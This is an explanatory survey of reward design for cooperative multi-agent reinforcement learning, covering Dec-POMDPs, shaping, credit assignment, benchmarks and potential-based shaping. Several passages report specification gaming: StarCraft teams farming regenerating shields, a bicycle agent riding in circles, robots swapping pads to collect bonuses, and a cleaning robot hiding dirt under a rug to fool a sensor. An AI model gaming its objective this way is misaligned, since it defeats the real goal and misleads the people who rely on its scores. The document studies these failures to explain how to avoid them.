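# Reward design for cooperative AI agents in environments that do not describe goals in words

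## Team rewards and environments without words

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so the designer has to express everything they want through the choice of reward, which is called reward design.

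In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents learns from reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives self-driving cars, drones and network traffic as examples, and notes that a single user can specify the overall goal in many such systems. According to *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), the reward determines what the team should achieve and, implicitly, how credit for a joint result is assigned to particular agents and decisions. It must do both in environments that mostly report their state as numbers or pixels, with no text explaining what those mean.

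### The formal setting

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a cycle that repeats at each time step. All the agents choose actions in parallel, each using only what it can observe locally. Each agent then gets a new observation, and the team gets one joint reward. The shared reward makes the problem cooperative, and the local observations make it decentralised. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

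In symbols, adapted slightly from Samvelyan and colleagues, a Dec-POMDP has these parts:

- $n$ agents, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$
- a set $S$ of states, where $s \in S$ is the true state of the environment
- an observation function $O$, which gives agent $i$ its local observation $o^i = O(s, i)$
- actions $a^i$, one per agent, which together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$
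- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a team reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number per time step, which every agent receives in full
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Each agent follows a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$, which assigns a probability to each action given $\tau^i$, the agent's own history of observations and actions. The history matters because a single observation can be ambiguous. In the StarCraft benchmark, for instance, an agent cannot tell a teammate who is far away from one who is dead. The joint policy $\pi$ is the collection of all $n$ policies, and learning aims to maximise

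$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode (one attempt at the task). The sum in the brackets is the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward today. Published scores often drop the discount. Urgun, for one, compares teams by the plain sum of rewards over an episode.

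Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that no polynomial-time algorithm solves Dec-POMDPs and that searching directly for an optimal joint policy is intractable. Practical methods settle for approximations, and most take advantage of the fact that training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to everything. Under *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the algorithm may use the full state while the team learns, but the finished policies must run on local observations alone. Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a widely used algorithm, works this way. A shared "critic" uses joint information to estimate how well the team is doing, and separate "actors" use those estimates to improve their own choices.

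### A room with two pads

In a toy problem, two robots are in a room divided into a 5 by 5 grid. At each time step, each robot moves one square or stays where it is. Two squares, A and B, are pads. When the robots are on both pads at the same time, a door opens, the team earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Every other step earns 0.

Both robots receive the same observation, a list of 24 numbers. The first four are coordinates, two for each robot. The other 20 are unlabeled on/off entries. One is on while a robot stands on pad A, another while a robot stands on pad B, and a third while the door is open. The remaining 17 are for other things in the room. Each entry keeps its place in the list from one step to the next, but nothing in the list indicates which three matter.

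### Sparse rewards, shaping rewards and credit

The robots' reward is a *task reward* because it expresses the real objective and is the measure of performance. It is also *sparse*, meaning that it is zero except at rare events, usually the completion of the task. A sparse task reward is hard to misread, but it provides little help with learning at first. Until the two robots happen to stand on both pads together, every episode returns 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) identify the main difficulty as the number of useful runs that each agent must first find through random exploration.

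The common remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate steps. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, write the reward on which agent $i$ trains as

$$\tilde{r}_{t,i} = r_{\text{task},t} + \lambda\, f_{t,i},$$

where $f_{t,i}$ is the shaping reward and $\lambda \geq 0$ is a fixed weight. The subscripts matter. The task reward carries no $i$, because everyone gets the same. The shaping reward does carry one, so it can pay the agent that took the useful step. A team with a single shared objective can therefore train on rewards that differ from member to member. Once training is over, only the task reward counts towards the team's score.

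Urgun and Gungor describe how shaping can lead agents to hoard resources or favour one subtask for the reward, while contributing nothing to the team's result. Some kinds of shaping reduce this problem or give agents a clearer learning signal, including those based on *potentials* (scores for states) and *difference rewards* (comparisons of the team's score with what it would have been without one agent's contribution).

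Shaping tries to ease *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions, and which agents' actions, caused a result. Part of the difficulty is the delay between actions and their result. In one StarCraft scenario, three ranged units face five melee fighters that beat them at close quarters. The ranged units can win only if they stay out of reach while the enemy chases them, and kill the fighters one by one. Samvelyan and colleagues report that this takes at least 100 time steps, so each unit makes a hundred or more moves that might deserve credit for the win.

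The other part of the problem is dividing credit among the team. Suppose the first robot walks straight to pad A and waits, while the second wanders for thirty steps and treads on pad B by accident. Both receive 1, so wandering is rewarded as much as waiting. In another episode the first robot does the same thing but receives 0 because the second never finds its pad. The first robot's reward depends on the second robot's behaviour, which it does not control and which changes as the second robot learns. Wong and colleagues also describe the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a good policy and a second holds back so as not to disturb it. They add that rewarding each agent for local results speeds up individual learning but encourages selfish behaviour that can lower the group's performance.

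Many papers divide credit among agents inside the learning algorithm. Value decomposition, for example, breaks an estimate of the team's future return into one part per agent. Urgun and Gungor object that such methods rely on a reward signal that is already dense enough. That seems right, at least early in learning, because if every episode so far has returned zero, there is no reward to divide.

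### Overcooked and the StarCraft challenge

Most experiments on reward design for teams use one of two benchmarks. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, based the first on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives every player 20 points. A cook has six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The original benchmark has five kitchen layouts, each of which makes coordination difficult in a different way. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, so one has to pass items to the other. Each cook observes the whole kitchen, so Overcooked is a Dec-POMDP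 without partial observability.

The task reward is 20 points per soup delivered, and it is sparse because each delivery needs a long chain of correct steps. Carroll and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for placing an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. They reduced these rewards steadily to zero during training. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) re-created the game in a library of fast multi-agent environments. Urgun gives the built-in shaping rewards there as 3, 3 and 5 points, given to the cook who takes the step. One soup involves three onion placements, one dish and one soup pick-up, so it earns $3 \times 3 + 3 + 5 = 17$ points of shaping before a delivery worth 20.

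"The default reward" in Overcooked can mean several things. Carroll and colleagues gradually reduced the shaping reward to zero, as JaxMARL's reference configuration does. Urgun kept it constant throughout training. Urgun and Gungor used the delivery reward alone as their baseline, without shaping. The significance of a percentage improvement over the default depends on which of these is the baseline, and the one without shaping is the easiest to beat.

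The second benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which uses the battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II* without its economy. A separate agent controls each allied unit and observes only what is within a fixed distance of it. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The aim is to win as large a share of battles as possible.

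SMAC's default training reward is shaped, with rewards for damage dealt, enemies killed and victory. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight copy of the benchmark, gives the bonuses as 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, with the total rescaled so that returns lie between 0 and 20. In a large battle, the intermediate rewards outweigh the reward for winning. When 27 marines face 30, the kill bonuses alone total 300, and damage adds more. Rutherford and colleagues report that a team acting at random in this battle gets about 10 of the 20 points. A team could therefore have a return of 10 there and still lose every time, which is a good reason to report win rates instead.

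SMAX, Rutherford and colleagues' own version, runs without the StarCraft II engine and always gives half of the total return for depleting enemy health and half for winning. Urgun separates the halves into a task reward and a shaping reward. The task reward is 1 when all the enemies are dead and at least one ally survives, so its average over episodes equals the win rate. The shaping reward is for reductions in enemy health. SMAX also includes scenarios modelled on SMACv2, a revision that randomises the battles. Rutherford and colleagues explain that on many of the original maps, a policy given only the time step and the identity of the unit it controls can win a fair number of battles.

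SMAC also has sparse-reward versions, but they differ enough that results on "sparse SMAC" from different papers are hard to compare. Samvelyan and colleagues supply an option that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) gives 1 when all the enemies are dead and nothing otherwise. It calls an easier variant from earlier work "semi-sparse" because that variant also rewards the team when a single enemy dies. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the ordinary dense reward in SMAClite and gives the total at the end of the episode. This reward is sparse only in its timing, since the total still counts damage and kills and so distinguishes a narrow defeat from a rout, which the win-or-nothing version cannot do.

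### Three forms of description

In reward design, a description is text that gives meaning to a task or a state. It comes in three forms. A *task manual* sets out the goal and the rules. A *state caption* describes the current situation in a sentence. *Informative variable names* are the labels programmers give to quantities in the source code or the simulator's output. The room with two pads, as set up above, has none of these. A manual for it might read "Stand on both pads at once to open the door", and a caption might read "The first robot is on pad A, pad B is empty and the door is shut". Informative names would label three of the anonymous entries `pad_a_pressed`, `pad_b_pressed` and `door_open`.

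An environment may have one form of verbal description and lack another. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, reproduces the Overcooked instructions that its human players read before they started. These cover how to move, how many onions go into the pot, when the soup is ready, and the goal of serving as many orders as possible. The agents of Carroll and colleagues received no instructions or captions, only a stack of 20 grids of numbers, each the size of the kitchen, with one grid for the player's position, others for the locations of the dispensers, and so on. The software does contain names. Urgun and Gungor had a language model write shaping rewards using the simulator's information signal, whose entries have named keys, and Urgun let a language model read the source code itself.

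Samvelyan and colleagues list what each unit in SMAC observes about the others near it: `distance`, `relative x`, `relative y`, `health`, `shield` and `unit_type`. Anyone who reads the paper or the code knows what these quantities are, but the agent gets only the values, without the names, each divided by its maximum and in a fixed order. For example, if an enemy is badly wounded, the agent receives a small number in the vector position for health.

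It therefore matters who has a description as well as whether one exists. The designer may have a manual in mind, a program that writes rewards may have the variable names, and the agents may have neither. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted a language model to plan for a team. They found that manuals are generally not available for multi-agent tasks and that, apart from a handful of text-based games, the usual environments provide no text about states or actions. To produce a manual, they gave a language model the LaTeX source of the paper that introduced the task, had it pick out the paragraphs about how the game works, and had it condense its answers about the game into one text. The paper did not help with the states and actions, which are defined in the environment's code, so they split the code into pieces by function and class, stored the pieces in a searchable database,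 and let the language model look up what it needed to turn a state into words.

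## Why a missing description makes a team objective hard

A designer has to define a team's objective clearly enough to tell whether any outcome meets it, and also supply a reward the team can learn from. A reward can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. In the room with two pads, a reward of 1 for opening the door specifies the objective exactly but gives no guidance to robots that have never opened it. A reward for moving closer to the nearest pad would guide them from the first step, but it specifies the wrong objective, because both robots could earn it by going to pad A.

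Researchers often train a team with one reward and evaluate it with another. In Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative food-gathering game, *LLM-ALSO* (2026) trains teams on dense rewards written by language models but evaluates them with the game's original sparse reward.

A description can name the goal and identify the parts of the state that count towards it, which is most of what stating an objective takes. It can also put the steps in order and suggest who should do what, which matters mainly for learning.

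### Counting the possible goals

Someone who had to write a reward for the two-pad room using only the robots' list of 24 numbers would have at least 3.5 billion or so candidate goals to choose from. The list contains four coordinates and 20 unlabelled on/off entries. A goal could require each on/off entry to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives $3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$ combinations. This is an undercount because it leaves out goals that involve the coordinates, either/or goals, and goals in which one thing has to happen before another.

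Small pieces of information shrink the list very quickly:

| What the person knows | Candidate goals left |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the 20 entries | 3,486,784,401 |
| The values of all 20 entries in one successful final state | 1,048,576 |
| Two entries must be on and the rest make no difference | 190 |
| The same, and which two entries are the pads | 1 |

The second row is $2^{20}$ because one example of success leaves two possibilities for each entry. If an entry was on, the goal may require it to be on or may ignore it, but cannot require it to be off. The third row roughly corresponds to knowing from a manual that the robots must stand on both pads, but having no explanation of the list. That leaves 190 possible goals, one for each way to choose two entries from 20. Only the variable names can identify which of these is correct.

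Variable names without a manual don't specify the goal. Someone who sees `pad_a_pressed`, `pad_b_pressed` and `door_open` will probably guess that it is to open the door, but the names would fit equally well in a room where the door should stay shut.

Since each well-chosen yes/no question can halve the list of 3.5 billion possibilities, 32 answers would be enough to identify the goal, but the environment contains nobody to answer. This is a problem for the designer rather than the robots, because a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to work out what the goal is. It only has to find behaviour that earns reward, and the difficulty of that search has to be calculated separately.

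### Finding the first success

A crude model of untrained robots wandering about places each robot on a random square, independently of the other, and lets robots share a square. There are $25 \times 25 = 625$ possible placements, and two of them open the door, since either robot can take either pad. The chance is 2/625, or about one in 312. With four robots and four pads, $4! = 24$ of the $25^4 = 390{,}625$ possible placements cover the pads, or about one in 16,276. Doubling the number of robots and pads makes success by chance about 52 times rarer.

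Some standard test problems have the same structure. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a multi-rover task in which the team has to observe points of interest, and each point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at once. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode. Raising the minimum makes the task harder, much as adding pads does.

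A designer who acts on a manual can improve these odds, but reading the manual to the robots would not change them. If the designer learns that each pad needs a robot, they can assign one pad to each robot and add a shaping reward for reaching it. Each robot then finds its own reward in one placement out of 25, however many teammates it has. This division of labour replaces one rare joint event with several individual events that are each more likely.

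Knowing the order of the steps also helps, and *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* calculates by how much in an idealised case. A walker starts at position 0 and wants to reach position $N$. Each step goes right with probability $p$, which is more than one half, and otherwise goes left. On average the walk takes $N/(2p-1)$ steps. If the walker knows that it must first reach positions $1, 2, \dots, N-1$ in turn, the expected saving is

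$$(N-1)\left(\frac{1}{2p-1} - \frac{2}{p} + 1\right).$$

With $N = 10$ and $p = 0.55$, the average falls from 100 steps to about 34. As $p$ approaches one half, the saving grows without limit. The formula applies if the walker goes straight back to its last checkpoint after any step backwards. That is a generous assumption, because the walker has to recognise a checkpoint when it reaches one. In the two-pad room, this means knowing which of the 20 entries belongs to a pad, so the problem of labels remains.

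People get much of this information from what things look like. In a video game, they expect to open doors with keys and climb ladders. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Dubey and colleagues in which people explored far less effectively once a game lacked such cues. A network with random initial weights starts with no such expectations, so the word "key" in its input would be no more useful to it than the number 7. A description helps only if its reader, whether the designer or a language model, already knows something about the world.

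### What is peculiar to teams

Unlabelled entries, a delayed reward and a long search for the first success are worse problems for teams, but a single robot that had to fetch a key and then open a door would face them too.

Other difficulties arise only when several agents learn together. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026), a position paper in favour of stating objectives in natural language, lists several. One is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents has $a$ actions, the team has $a^n$ joint actions. In ALEM, a survival game discussed below, three agents with 60 actions each have 216,000 joint actions at every step. Another difficulty is that teammates keep learning, so a reward that suits the team's current behaviour may stop working later in training.

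In the two-pad room, for example, if the first robot usually goes to pad A, the second does best by learning to go to B. If the first then starts going to B more often, what the second has learned becomes wrong, although neither the room nor the reward has changed. Assigning each robot to a fixed pad would remove this particular instability, but someone would have to choose the assignment, because the sentence "Stand on both pads at once" does not specify one.

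A team reward also rewards idle agents for the others' work. A third robot added to the room with two pads, for example, would be rewarded for what the other two do. With a single team reward, no agent can gain at the team's expense, so individual and collective interests do not conflict, although Su and colleagues mention free-riding alongside the prisoner's dilemma and other such conflicts. The third robot's problem is that its reward carries almost no information about its own actions. A description could reveal that the room needs only two robots, or that the third has some other job.

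*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that sharing a reward makes learning harder as teams grow. It introduces Craftax-MA, a multi-agent version of Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down through nine levels. An agent earns reward the first time in an episode that it completes each achievement on a list. When all agents shared the rewards, MAPPO's average return per agent fell as the team grew. With individual rewards, the gap between small and large teams was narrower. The paper attributes this difference to noisy credit assignment. It also notes that larger teams compete for food, water and stone, and collection of these fell even with individual rewards, so sharing explains only part of the decline.

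### How often environments supply text

Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that multi-agent environments seldom come with manuals and almost never describe states or actions in words. Two recent benchmarks show how far this is still true.

Al Omari and colleagues released Craftax-MA in November 2025 together with Craftax-Coop, a version in which a miner, a forager and a warrior depend on one another. At release, both offered observations as pixels or symbols, with no description in words. In Craftax-Coop, the symbolic observation is a list of 8,728 numbers for each agent. The researchers planned to add text later so that language models could play.

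ALEM, which extends Craftax-Coop, is a counterexample. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, gave it a text interface as well as pixels and symbols. A language model playing the game receives the rules, the crafting recipes, a description of the nearby terrain, its teammates' health and a list of legal actions. When a task needs several agents, the text specifies how many and whether they must act at the same moment or one after another. The text therefore serves as both a manual and a state caption. However, the reinforcement learning interface still provides only pixels or symbols, so a team trained in the ordinary way receives none of this text.

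ALEM also offers a rare measurement of how much such text helps. On the Hard setting, a team of copies of the language model Gemma-4-31B-it earned 0.7% of the maximum reward from coordinated tasks when given the full rules of the underlying Craftax game, and 8.8% when Tessera and colleagues added rules for coordination and cues about particular targets during play. The comparison covers one model and adds the coordination rules and cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also concerns agents that read text as they act, not a designer writing a reward. Still, it suggests that general knowledge of a game is a poor substitute for being told which tasks need a partner.

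Text about a task also exists outside its interface. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* relies on descriptions of the task and the state's format, and claims that both are easy to extract from the task's documentation. Du and colleagues mostly assume that a captioner is available, reasoning that a simulator's true state provides captions without extra work. Both claims are fair for well-documented games, but they depend on somebody having already written down what the numbers in the state mean, which is much less likely for a new simulator or a collection of raw sensor readings.

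So the diagnosis still holds, but with a qualification. Some cooperative environments now have text interfaces, mainly because researchers want to test language models in them. But in January 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that the field had no standard benchmarks that state the team's objective in natural language and check whether the resulting behaviour matches it. They called on researchers to build them.

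### When a program can check for success

A sceptic could reply that the objective doesn't need to be described in words if code can specify it. In a StarCraft battle, for example, a few lines of code can determine who has won and return 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

The sceptic has a good case about stating the objective. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) defends the 0/1 reward on the ground that it requires no domain knowledge beyond the task specification. Such a reward can also match the objective better than one that looks more helpful. The StarCraft benchmark's default reward for damage counts damage to enemies' shields as well as to their health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shields regenerate once a unit has been out of combat for a while, so a team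 can be rewarded for damaging the same shield more than once. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, recalls that trained teams learned to exploit this. They maximised their reward but played badly. A reward given only for winning does not have this loophole, and a description in English would not have stated the objective any better.

An objective can be exact and still not be enough for agents to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss as straightforward for evaluation, but reports that baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from it. Its games were two-player fights, so the algorithms failed even without teammates to coordinate with.

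*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) reports some of the most informative experiments on cooperative tasks. It uses the Laser Learning Environment, a grid in which coloured agents must reach an exit. An agent can block a laser beam of its own colour so that the others can cross, but a beam of any other colour kills it. The team gains 1 for each gem collected and each agent that exits, and loses 1 if an agent dies. The goal is precise and visible, since the exit is a specific square and every agent sees the whole grid.

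Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on a map with four agents and three lasers, running each with 16 random seeds. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to discover useful subgoals. Neither did better than value decomposition, which earlier work had found could not complete the map. The likely obstacle is that blocking a beam for a teammate is essential but earns no reward, which the researchers call "zero-incentive dynamics". When they removed this dynamic, the subgoal algorithms completed the task easily.

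A follow-up experiment used a smaller map with two lasers and added a shaping reward for the first time each agent crossed each beam. This reward was potential-based, so it did not change the best policy, and the team learned a good policy much faster with it. The timing of the reward also mattered. When it was delayed by one to four steps, the results got worse as the delay increased, even though the number of rewards stayed the same.

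Another of their tests shows that the proportion of rewarded transitions is a poor guide to difficulty. In a small maze with 101 possible transitions, three of them rewarded, they disabled up to four unrewarded ones. This raised the proportion, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

None of these experiments used text. The researchers knew that crossing the lasers was the crucial step and built that knowledge into the reward. Another designer could have learned the same thing from a one-line manual ("Block the beam of your own colour so that the others can pass"). It is hard to see how the agents could have learned it from success alone. Some methods look for subgoals by comparing successful episodes with failed ones, but as Molinghen and Lenaerts observe, this comparison is impossible when no episode succeeds.

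Larger benchmarks show a similar pattern, even though they reward many achievements instead of a single win. Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO on Craftax-Coop for 5 billion steps, but the last 4 billion added only 2% of the maximum reward. By the end, fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third of the nine levels. The researchers saw that most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst, long after they should have gathered food or water. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit lost raised returns noticeably. A person who reads the words "food" and "water" would immediately connect them with survival, but an algorithm that receives them as two of 8,728 input values has to learn the connection from deaths that come many steps later.

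On ALEM's Hard setting, the best trained team reached 18% of the maximum reward after 3 billion steps. ALEM gives coordination bonuses only to the agents who take part, so rewarding idle teammates is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score. The building tasks were the hardest. They require the team to gather materials, work through a chain of tools, meet at one site and build together. Teams trained for a billion steps earned none of the reward available for these tasks. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the rules in text and no training in the game, earned 7% of that reward, and no other language model earned more than 2%. Text and general knowledge seem to help a little here.

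Agents may still be able to learn from a bare success signal. The trained team's score on ALEM was still rising when training ended at 3 billion steps. Researchers also make the rewards in some of these tasks sparse on purpose. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) removes the intermediate rewards from one set of robot tasks and ties the StarCraft reward to the battle's outcome to test exploration. The goal-reaching method in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* does comparatively well on SMAX with a 0/1 reward and no text. Either a description or better exploration can help when the learning signal is weak.

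The sceptic's case also depends on a check already existing. Whoever wrote the check for SMAX had to know which variables held the health of enemies and allies, and the finished program covers only the objective they had in mind. A new user who wants the team to win without losing its medic has to find the medic's health in the state, and a program that returns 1 for any victory does not help them. In the two-pad room, a user who wants the robots to keep the door shut again faces 3.5 billion candidates. Even when there is a check for the whole task, there may be none for its parts. When Li and colleagues divided tasks into subgoals, the environment rewarded a delivered soup or a victory but offered no way to tell whether an agent had completed its own part, so they had a language model write those checks.

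Some objectives have no obvious check. Du and colleagues point out that Crafter, the simpler game on which Craftax builds, has no single main task, so researchers measure progress through a list of achievements. Su and colleagues give the example of robots that should "collaborate efficiently", which they take to include sensible division of the work, little duplicated effort, smooth handovers and recovery from failures. A designer could write a test for each, but would have to decide what counts as a smooth handover and how much delay to accept for a smoother one.

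Words can express a team objective but do not make it precise. Su and colleagues acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" could mean that agents should share resources, keep out of each other's way or actively help one another, and a language model might write a different reward for each reading. Li and colleagues expect their language-based approach to help less where human common sense is irrelevant to the task or cannot be put into words, or where the state is not naturally described in a sentence. Two robot arms carrying a sheet of glass might be such a case, because even if every force reading had a clear name, a caption would lose the small differences that determine whether the glass breaks.

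## Writing the shaping reward by hand

The designer of the two-pad room knows, without a manual, which of the 20 on/off entries belong to the pads, and can write a shaping reward that refers to them. The robots still receive 24 unlabelled numbers, but the designer's knowledge now reaches them through the rewards they earn for some moves.

People can also read such a reward and argue about it. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained teams of up to eight agents to carry items around a simulated factory, where each item has to visit several machines. In the fullest version of their reward, an agent gets 1 for each processing task it completes. It loses 0.1 for each time step, 0.2 for operating a machine, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths, 0.4 for colliding with another agent and 1 for ignoring an emergency signal. A factory manager who knows nothing about machine learning could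 object that the penalty for a collision should be more than two-fifths of the reward for a task.

Potential-based shaping is also proven to leave the best behaviour exactly as the task reward defines it, even if the designer's idea of progress is poor.

### A bonus that backfires

Suppose each robot stands next to its own pad, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the designer adds 1 to the team's reward whenever a robot steps onto a pad. The bonus looks harmless because the robots have to step onto the pads to open the door. If both step on at once, they earn 3, which is two bonuses plus 1 for the door, and the episode ends.

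They can earn more by taking turns. One robot steps onto pad A, then steps off just as the other steps onto pad B, and they go on swapping like this. There is never a robot on both pads at the same time, so the door stays shut and the team collects a bonus at every step:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10.$$

A good learning algorithm will find the loop that returns 10. A discount factor below two-thirds prevents this, because the loop is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is then less than 3. Short episodes don't prevent it, because four steps of taking turns already return 3.44, which is more than 3. The same bonus can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on the discount factor, which many people would not think of as part of the reward.

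*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the best-known real case. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving.

### Potential-based shaping

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the shaping reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer writes a potential $\Phi(s)$, a score for every state. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

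$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and pays when it moves back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Most of the sum cancels because the potential of every state between the start and the end appears twice, with opposite signs. For example, the step into $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the step out of it contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The result is the same in a task that never ends, provided the potential is bounded, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero.

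The starting state does not depend on what anyone does. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return from the task reward, the expected return with shaping is therefore

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The argument doesn't depend on how many agents there are or what each can observe, so it also applies to the joint policies of a team with a shared reward.

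In the two-pad room, let $\Phi$ be the number of pads with a robot on them, and zero once the episode ends. When the robots take turns, the first step onto a pad earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Each later swap leaves one pad occupied, so it earns $0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$. After discounting, these small charges add up to exactly 0.9, and the loop is worth nothing. The table compares the discounted returns for the whole team:

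| What the robots do | Task reward alone | With 1 for each step onto a pad | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at once | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One steps onto a pad, the other follows a step later | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Take turns forever | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Never touch a pad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potential gives the same totals as the task reward because both pads start empty. If a robot had started on a pad, every total in the last column would be lower by 1.

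A shaping reward that adds nothing to the total can still help because of its timing. A robot that steps onto a pad alone gets 0.9 immediately, whereas the task reward would give it nothing. If the two robots land on random squares, at least one pad is occupied in 96 of the 625 possible placements, but only two placements open the door. The learning algorithm therefore gets useful feedback long before the first success.

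#### What the proof requires

The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise the team keeps a leftover reward that depends on how the episode ended. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that breaking this rule changes the solution the agent settles on.

The shaping reward and the learning algorithm must also use the same discount factor. Ritz and colleagues used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments, and judged that the mismatch made little practical difference. It would matter in the two-pad room. With 1 in the shaping formula and 0.9 in the algorithm, a robot that steps onto a pad and stays there forever earns the team 1, as much as opening the door at once. If the potential counted 2 for each pad, staying on the pad would earn twice as much as opening the door.

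Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any shaping reward that depends on transitions but lacks the potential form may make a worse policy look best. Some of these bonuses are still safe, such as the one for stepping onto a pad when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but the designer has to check each case. Many designers instead fade the shaping reward out during training, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked, so that the last stage uses the task reward alone. By then, however, a team may have formed habits that are hard to unlearn.

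Designers can revise a potential during training and keep the guarantee. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that the sum still collapses if each step scores the state the agent leaves with the potential in force at departure, and the state it enters with the potential in force at arrival. Algorithms that store and reuse old experience can break this rule by accident if they recalculate the arrival score with a newer potential but not the departure score.

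#### What the proof leaves open

A potential is in effect a guess about how good each state is. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved this for algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. For these algorithms, adding potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as filling the table with the potential before training starts. If the guess were perfect, the best action in every state would score 0 and all others would score less, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. If the guess is bad, the agent has to unlearn it, and the proof does not cover how long that takes.

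The theory also applies only loosely to neural networks. Adding a constant to the potential should not change which policy is best, but according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning.

More seriously, potential-based shaping provably preserves the optimum of the task reward even when the task reward is wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a room with four patches of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Osei trained it on the sensor's count, with potential-based shaping that guided it towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. The trained robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt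 to the bin. The experiment used one robot and one fixed layout, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either, because shaping of this form cannot correct the reward it is added to.

### Several agents learning at once

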